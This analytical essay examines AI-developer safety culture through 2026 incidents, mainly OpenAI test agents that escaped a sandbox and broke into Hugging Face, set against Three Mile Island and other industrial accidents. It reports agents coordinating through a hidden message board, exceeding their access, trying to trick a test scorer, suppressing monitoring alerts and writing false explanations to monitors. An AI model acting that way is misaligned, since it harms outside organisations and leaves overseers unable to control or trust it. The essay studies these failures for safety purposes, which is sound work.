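A capability test measures the most a model can do, so that its developer knows what safeguards the model will need before release. One such test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident says the company runs ExploitGym without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because they would hide the model's real ability. The model works inside a sandbox, an environment separate from the company's other systems and the public internet.

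Staff expected the sandbox to block unauthorised connections and to let them see what each model did on the network. But the sandbox had an opening, because agents could reach an internal service that supplied the extra software some tests needed.

OpenAI had also left out other protections that might have helped. An employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software controls used in its products could cut the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100.

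The risk to outsiders is roughly the chance that an agent tries to get out, multiplied by the chance that the sandbox fails to contain it. If agents try a hundred times as often, the sandbox must fail a hundredth as often to keep the risk the same. OpenAI could justify removing the other safeguards only because it trusted the sandbox, and removing them left the sandbox as almost the only protection.

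### Warnings before the break-in

The first clear signs came in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents in supposedly separate runs left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI describes no decision at this stage about whether to stop the agents. The team could have alerted the people in charge of incident response, but whatever it reported, those leaders still did not know about the message board in early July.

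On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board and the service that hosted it to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

This was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in, which came two weeks later. The staff on call could see the problem and had time to deal with it. They also seem to have had the authority and the means, since the run continued on their advice. But they may not have understood how serious the problem was. The day before, agents had gained administrator access to the service that hosted the message board, and OpenAI didn't discover this until 5 July.

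The responders' decision may have looked more reasonable on that Saturday than it does now. Alarms are hard to interpret during a hacking test, because signs of hacking usually mean that the model is doing the assigned task. But the agents were supposed to attack the test's targets, not OpenAI's own network, and the responders already knew that the activity had spread there.

Pausing would also have cost little compared with the harm it might have prevented. Suppose a pause cost OpenAI $200,000 and a break-in at another company would do $50 million of harm. The pause would be worthwhile for society if it had more than a 0.4% chance of preventing the break-in.

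The agents' activity became so heavy that the service went down late on 4 July. Another alert followed the next day, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's developer. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

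The responders had the power to stop the agents and used it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. So the incident looked like a software flaw to repair, when it also showed that agents were helping one another get past their restrictions. This fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, because the warning got lost without anyone needing to hide it.

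An internal team, an on-call shift and incident responders each knew part of what had happened. Combining their reports might have revealed the pattern, although knowing about every oil leak did not help the inspector at Eastern Air Lines. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July both came on weekends, so the people on call may have had fewer colleagues to consult.

### How OpenAI found out

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI could have stopped it by ending the tests, but nobody there knew it was happening. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible.

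The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, wanting to know whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems. At first, nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

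OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible, and an alert about something else led to the discovery. If agents had not also been attacking OpenAI's systems that Sunday, the company might not have known until Hugging Face traced the server name.

### Could staff shut the agents down?

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

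OpenAI had fully blocked new runs by 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack had been shut down. But on 29 July, the company shut down another version from the same family, which it had identified since that report. Staff could stop what they found, but apparently had no quick way to be sure they had found everything. OpenAI says it is building tools to let responders halt tests across the company by agent or by type of test.

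A more serious claim appears in a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to Bonta, OpenAI also disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is Bonta's summary of the disclosure, and it does not establish that staff ever tried to shut an agent down and failed.

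A shutdown button is of little use to staff who receive no alert. An AI agent that can disable its monitor could cause harm and also block the alert, whereas a leaking engine seal can't switch off the oil-pressure warning. If an agent did both, that would be a common-cause failure, and engineers' estimates for pumps and valves offer little guidance on how likely it is.

### What OpenAI concluded

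OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and recommends several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, an approach already familiar to nuclear engineers.

The company has since expanded its use of software that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the alert on 27 June reached staff two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

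A more important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after an alert unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA originally did.

The rule will be hard to follow if most alerts are false, because staff will feel pressure to clear them quickly. Half an hour is also a short time to judge activity like June's, which OpenAI took weeks to understand.

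### The outside review and its limits

OpenAI asked two research organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, three people did the analysis in six days, with well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries to examine. Working ten hours a day each, they would have had 180 hours in total, but reading a million entries at one per second would have taken about 278 hours. The three relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

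OpenAI also gave the reviewers much of the data late. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that their understanding of the events "shifted greatly" when they received a much more complete dataset near the end. Another week of review might have changed it again.

OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July. (Forlini gives 7 to 13 July, which was the focus of the transcripts.) The longer period includes the decision of 27 June and the security incident of 5 July. It excludes the late-May observation and the week after the break-in, when OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and did during the excluded times.

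The review still added a different explanation of the agents' behavior. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers by then. They think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might just hide the solutions better, which would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer.

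METR called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. But the reviewers depended on OpenAI for information, as the FAA had depended on Boeing. OpenAI chose who would investigate and what they could see, and it will decide what to do about the findings.

### One contractor, four companies

Irregular is an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees that tests models for several of the largest AI developers. In a typical test, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack and tells it that the environment is safe and that it should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal.

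In the tests that went wrong, the models had access to the real internet. In an incident separate from the Hugging Face one, one of OpenAI's models broke into a website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. One of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been ordered to attack and falsely assured that it was safe, which removed any reason for caution they might have had.

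Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported in November. He said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended and that the models had not subverted them. He has disclosed few technical details, so outsiders can't easily check this. His explanation does not cover why one person's mistake was enough to cause the failure. A simple automatic test before each session of whether the sandbox could reach the internet would have been a second safeguard.

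Anthropic discovered the problem while analysing data from its tests and told Irregular, its contractor, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Meta learned about its own case from Irregular. Lahav says the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. If so, the hard part was noticing the fault. Security experts said monitoring could have caught the internet connection in time to stop the tests. Google later became the fourth developer to disclose an incident, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026).

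From the point of view of one developer, hiring Irregular adds a check. But when four developers hire the same firm, one mistake there can affect them all. Suppose any testing firm has a 5% chance each year of making a mistake that affects all its customers:

| | Four separate firms | One shared firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer has an incident | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all four have one in the same year | 1 in 160,000 | 5% |
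| Average number of developers affected per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Sharing a contractor does not increase the average number of incidents, and it makes an incident-free year more likely. But failures happen together, so four developers may have to stop testing at once, with no unaffected firm to take over, and they all lose confidence in results they had planned to use in release decisions. If each had used a different firm, a strange result at one could have prompted the others to check their own arrangements.

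Sharing a contractor also helped here, because once Anthropic found the problem, Irregular could fix it for everyone. But this depended on at least one customer checking the contractor's work carefully enough to find the mistake.

### When do outsiders learn about an incident?

An organisation whose systems an agent has entered may have to wait for the developer to discover what happened, and then for the developer to report it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to discover its role and told Hugging Face that same day.

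Delays in detection and notification need separate dates because better monitoring would shorten only the detection delay. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, which would have been before the break-in at Hugging Face. The article doesn't include the date OpenAI discovered the access or the date it told the Australian authorities, so it is unclear whether any delay came from slow detection or slow notification.

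The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Booth explains that new laws in California and New York require large developers to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that duty begins when a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach.

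Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, cites an NBC News report that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. The cases are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The count is also little guide to how often control fails without the total number of runs, which may be in the millions.

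CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. If the employee who spoke to Booth was right about monitoring, the assurance of constant oversight was false. No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

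### Loss of control or poor security?

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He told Booth that the incident was a wake-up call about losing control of powerful AI, and wondered what to expect from much more capable models if developers could not contain this one. The OpenAI employee said that nobody can patch every weakness a creative AI might find. If they are right, better sandboxes will help for a while but will not be enough.

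Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". In a post that Common Dreams quotes, she says using them confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function, when people had directed the AI to do the task and given it the access it needed. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that one with a link to a download service was never truly sealed.

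Fried and Sabin report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that many security experts agree basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Bonta goes further, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blaming a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He is suing OpenAI, so he has an interest in making the attack look easy to foresee, but the company's own dates give his claim a good deal of support.

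Khlaaf's explanation fits the Irregular tests well. If Lahav's account is accurate, the isolation was never in place, so the tests don't show whether a model can escape a properly configured sandbox. They do show that models ordered to attack may not stop when their target turns out to be real.

The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. The agents exploited some previously unknown software flaws, which correct settings alone would not have removed. A physically disconnected system would probably have contained the agents anyway, though it would have made some tests slower or impossible. Staff also had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and a full stop after any of them would probably have prevented the break-in.

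"Loss of control" still accurately describes what happened at OpenAI, because its agents were attacking another company for days without anyone at OpenAI knowing or wanting it. But this does not mean that nobody could have controlled them. Khlaaf is right that the phrase can distract from decisions people made, such as running the tests without monitoring and letting the run continue on 27 June.

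The models' greater capability helps explain why those decisions became dangerous. A leaky sandbox has a wide safety margin when the model inside is too weak to find the leak. The margin shrinks as developers put better models into the same sandbox, even if nobody changes a setting. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, gave Fried and Sabin a similar explanation, blaming both capabilities that had grown faster than expected and things the company could have done better internally.

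If Khlaaf and the security experts are right, such break-ins should become rare once developers disconnect the most dangerous tests, monitor them, and stop them when an alert remains unexplained. If agents still get out after that, Hobbhahn's concern will be much harder to answer.

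## Do AI developers face the same pressures as other hazardous industries?

OpenAI's decision to let its hacking test continue on 27 June may have been an ordinary mistake by a weekend shift. Barkett and colleagues think such mistakes have deeper causes. They compare AI developers with NASA before Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Boeing, and argue as follows:

- Four conditions came before those disasters: production pressure, false reassurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.
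- These conditions work through normal procedures, so an organisation can complete every safety check and still have a disaster.
- All four exist at AI developers.
- AI developers are therefore prone to drift towards failure, however capable their models become.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

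Barkett and colleagues are less clear about how much the cases have in common. They describe the four conditions as a shared pattern, but also write that these "appeared singly" in the older cases and come together only in AI. Three Mile Island is their example of structural secrecy. Operators had got used to handling small anomalies with improvised workarounds that they didn't report. When a relief valve stuck open in March 1979, contradictory instrument readings misled them, and their training hadn't covered that combination of faults. If one or two of the conditions were enough to cause each disaster, AI developers may be in more danger than NASA was, as Barkett and colleagues believe, but no past case would then show what all four do together.

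### Are all four conditions present?

Production pressure is the easiest to document. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. OpenAI was also preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

People inside the industry feel this pressure too. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and that no developer felt able to slow down alone. Similarly, the two firms in the earlier calculation would both gain from a compulsory delay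 that neither would choose on its own.

Barkett and colleagues go further and claim that the burden of proof at AI developers has shifted as it did at NASA. They cite mostly theoretical work, including a 2014 book and a 2016 model of an AI race, which can't show how any company makes decisions now. OpenAI's own account of 27 June is better evidence, though it covers only one decision at one company.

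The second condition, reassurance from past success, arises when developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI shortly before October 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. If all 12 launches carried the same risk and none led to a catastrophe, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 22% chance of catastrophe at each launch. Newer models are also more capable, so the early launches are even weaker evidence about the next one.

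As examples of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and said their employers put products first. One of them is Jan Leike, who until May 2024 led OpenAI's work on alignment (trying to make AI systems act according to human goals and values). His case fits production pressure better, because his warning had reached the people in charge and they disagreed with it. Leike wrote that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" about priorities for quite some time, according to Fortune (2024). A much clearer example of structural secrecy is the agents' message board, which OpenAI's security leaders didn't know about for weeks.

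Independent oversight of AI developers is weak, but it seems to be growing from almost nothing, so "erosion" is the wrong word for the fourth condition. Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX. But the FAA had decades of authority to lose, whereas Barkett and colleagues call AI governance "embryonic". Outside checks on developers increased in 2026, with METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in, promises to admit embedded evaluators and a voluntary White House accord. A more lasting problem is that people learn to evaluate advanced models mainly by building them, so most of the expertise stays with the developers.

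### Drift or learning?

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Researchers resign and companies rewrite their policies both when an organisation is drifting and when it is learning under difficult conditions.

They suggest distinguishing learning from drift by looking at how companies revise their safety policies over time. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety evidence and make its limits stronger or more precise. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, loosen the rules and make more allowance for competition. They do not apply this test to any actual revision, leaving that to future research.

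Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 looks like drift, because it loosened a safety rule and made the rule depend partly on competition. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

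But Anthropic made this change openly and deliberately, unlike the NASA officials in Vaughan's account, who gradually stopped seeing erosion as a problem. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good if a less careful rival takes the lead, but every developer can make that argument about the others.

OpenAI's reorganisation is harder to classify. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Constantin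 concludes that no single team has the whole picture, though Jain presumably does.

The reorganisation came a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and before the planned share sale, so its timing is consistent with both learning from the break-in and drift under commercial pressure. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI had also dissolved two earlier safety teams, one in 2024 and one in February 2026. It matters more whether the people who took over the work can still delay a launch, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

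The pauses of August and September are evidence that AI developers are learning. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training while they investigated what their models had done (Fortune, 2026). In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused for the second time in three months (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*).

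Each of these decisions responded to a safety concern and delayed the company. However, the two rivals paused during the same summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. Fortune adds that both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. A pause is also temporary and doesn't oblige the company to stop next time, whereas Anthropic's old pledge would have.

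By late November, OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that it said could slow releases. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" across the industry, which developers would exceed only as they came to understand how their models behave, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Adopting such limits on its own would be strong evidence of learning by OpenAI, but limits that depend on rivals agreeing have the same weakness as Anthropic's February policy.

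A few mixed decisions can't settle the question. Suppose a drifting company loosens its rules in 70% of revisions and a learning company does so in 30%. Five loosenings in a row would be about 69 times as likely at the drifting company as at the learning one, but three loosenings and two tightenings would be only 2.3 times as likely. The test also works poorly when safety incidents and competitive events fall within the same few weeks, as they did in the summer of 2026.

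### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives outsiders an argument they can check. The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argues that to do severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings. It presents test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

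*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument in which six people spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the model was not safe to use.

DeepMind's claim about stealth depends on human oversight. DeepMind argues that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar supervision would need comparable skill. The reviewers object that DeepMind doesn't say who would check the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut the model down. An AI also works faster than an employee and can produce more than people have time to read. Many copies of one model may make the same mistake, a common-cause failure. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of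 the time without being detected.

The reviewers also give examples of severe harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about sabotage. But if careless mistakes can get past ordinary checks, sabotage disguised as a mistake probably can too.

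Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task. A model may also fail a test on purpose, or happen not to use an ability it has. The reviewers concluded that the results were only weak evidence that the model would lack these abilities in real use.

Their broadest criticism is that testing a product cannot replace assurance of the organisation behind it. They give four reasons:

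- The developer may change the model after the tests.
- The testing software may have flaws, or the model may tamper with it.
- Managers may weaken oversight to save money.
- The staff who judge the results may lack the necessary skills or a culture that lets them object.

Aviation and nuclear regulators have long required evidence about organisations as well as products, and older accidents show why. A flight test of an early 737 MAX couldn't have shown that Boeing would later make MCAS stronger without repeating its failure analysis. But an organisation can also complete an approval process without properly checking safety, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

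According to the reviewers, DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including that people may trust an AI more than an employee and supervise it less to save money, but still expected its argument to hold for the near future. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft. The reviewers praised it for publishing the argument and the tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve the model or had written it as research. If it was only research, the review is evidence that the method was weak, but not that DeepMind made a bad decision.

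### What insiders can establish

Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. His main complaint was about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wants developers to rely more on safety experts from other fields and, before building much more capable models, to work out how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching.

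OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This may be true, but it hardly answers Robinson, because a company that pauses after its agents break out is still fixing problems as they emerge. Small failures in real use can teach developers things that laboratory tests miss, but iterative deployment works only while the failures stay small enough to correct. Robinson thinks an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown.

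*Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware) reports that he also cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. That would be more serious than anything in California's complaint about disabled monitoring, but the article gives no details.

Money is a weak explanation for criticism like Robinson's. If he still owns shares, he loses money when his criticism hurts the company. If he has sold them, he has little financial reason to exaggerate, although a critic may have other motives, such as attention or a new career. Disclosure would still be useful, and some online commenters who suspect the motives of people who resign on grounds of conscience want them to disclose their shareholdings.

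Staff who stay also have reasons to keep quiet. In October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, replied that the public needed to know what kind of information could justify the dismissals. Without knowing this, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a security breach or discouraged a warning.

Barkett and colleagues propose looking for agreement among independent accounts by former staff. But people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff, and those who are content with safety rarely publish essays about it. Former colleagues also read and influence one another, so several similar accounts may be weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. They may also have left for different reasons. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week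 in February 2026, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) notes that their exact reasons varied. Fortune (2024) reported that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo suspected others had resigned for reasons like his, but couldn't speak for all of them.

Current employees who speak under their own names avoid part of this problem. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. This is good evidence that senior staff hold the belief, but much weaker evidence that it is correct.

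The same distinction applies to Axios's 24 November report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that staff had found these models difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written false explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some sources wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problem could be fixed. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

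Insiders could have observed the false explanations, and the companies' records could confirm them. The researcher's prediction is a judgement about the future, on which informed outsiders may be just as reliable. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the concern isn't limited to one disgruntled employee, but not how common it is at companies with thousands of staff. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit first. International Business Times UK points out that the report neither names them nor includes a response from executives to that accusation.

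Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back releases even at a cost, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI's reply was about its new requirements. As reported, neither company denied that models hid their reasoning.

Insiders' claims are more credible when a company confirms them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in September that developers often run models internally without safeguards. Gioino notes that both companies had already acknowledged that this was true of their own incidents. Anthropic, for example, said its models had run without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

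### How far does the comparison hold?

Nobody can inspect an AI model as directly as engineers inspected the shuttle's O-rings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that developers have created entire divisions to interpret what they have built. A model may also conceal a fault. Barkett and colleagues argue that this increases the danger, because people can't correct what they can't see. But it also makes their theory harder to apply. O-ring erosion clearly departed from the shuttle's design, but many kinds of AI behaviour have no comparable standard, and whatever developers usually do becomes the norm.

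Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how new AI is. Approval processes, incentives and reporting lines affect its safety, and investigators have studied these in other industries for decades. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, rewards for habitual sceptics and serious self-examination after near misses. Unlike Robinson, they reject the focus on hypothetical superintelligent systems, but they too want developers to learn from aviation and nuclear power. That advice therefore doesn't depend on believing that AI could escape human control.

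AI also changes faster than aircraft or reactors, so a good safety record goes out of date sooner. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing used the success of MCAS on a military tanker to argue that the system was safe on the 737 MAX, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it relies on the last model's record to justify releasing the next one.

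AI developers discuss these risks far more openly than Boeing or the nuclear industry did. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Tom's Hardware, though a prospectus has to warn investors about risks, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Such openness gives outsiders something to check, but it doesn't control the risk, just as formal reviews of the O-rings didn't stop the shuttle from launching.

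The speed of software corrections is an advantage. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, while a new booster joint takes years. But finding the right correction can still be slow. The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months while Boeing revised its MCAS software and regulators checked the result. Software also spreads mistakes quickly. Knight Capital's faulty code sent about 1,500 orders a second.

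Despite these differences, other industries' lessons about decisions apply to AI better than their lessons about equipment, such as failure rates for pumps and valves. People who want to continue after an unexplained warning should still have to show that continuing is safe. This matters more for AI, because developers understand their systems less well and a good record goes out of date sooner. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date should also be able to stop the launch of a shuttle or a model.

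Learning from accidents did much to make flying safe, but it may transfer less well to AI. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to reverse or even reconstruct. Developers would then have to learn mostly from smaller incidents, such as those of 2026. Other companies can do that only if the developer involved publishes enough detail.

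## Can dangerous systems be run safely, and what has made the difference?

Learning from small failures helps only if people can recognise the next failure when it starts. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that in some systems nobody can. He called accidents in these systems "normal" because they come from the system's design, however good the staff are.

The systems that worried Perrow, such as nuclear plants, are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. A restaurant kitchen is complex in this way, but it isn't tightly coupled, because the cook can serve salad if the oven breaks. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads quickly and there is little slack for fixing it. This is true of a row of dominoes,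 though the row isn't complex, since anyone can see what will happen next.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

On 28 March 1979, a faulty valve at the Pennsylvania plant probably let water into equipment that purified the feedwater, and the main feedwater pumps stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two of their valves closed after a routine test. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water drain away. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, because the light showed only which signal the valve had received.

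Emergency pumps began to replace the lost cooling water. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, but they could see the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the system under pressure. They feared that filling the tank completely would damage the plant, so they cut the emergency flow by about half. The core overheated, and inspections years later showed that about half of it had melted.

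Perrow thinks cutting the flow was a mistake only in hindsight. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to switch some off, and the computer's printout ran up to an hour and a half late. Some experts at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also feared a full pressuriser. The design left little time to think, because its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some rival designs. After the accident, operators were told to keep the water flowing. Within months, this proved dangerous at another plant, and the old advice largely returned.

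The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, replies that management failures readily explain the accident. Much of the evidence is in Perrow's own article. The same kind of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. In September 1977, one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it did any damage.

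Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. The memo went to the customer-service division and stayed there for months. A colleague asked the responsible manager about it at a water cooler. The manager replied that there was no problem, but the colleague couldn't tell which of two problems he meant. The company sent out the warning after the Three Mile Island accident.

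Perrow argues in his defence that organisations always have more warnings than they can use. American plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. But one full-time employee could have read them all at an hour per report. Remembering the right report in the middle of an emergency is much harder, so that part of Perrow's argument still holds.

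Hopkins explains Three Mile Island better than Perrow does, because the same valve had failed before and other operators had responded in the same way. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins also argues that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its concepts poorly. For example, Perrow expected about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, but he left "serious" undefined, so nobody can check the forecast. No American power reactor has had a core melt since Three Mile Island.

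### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

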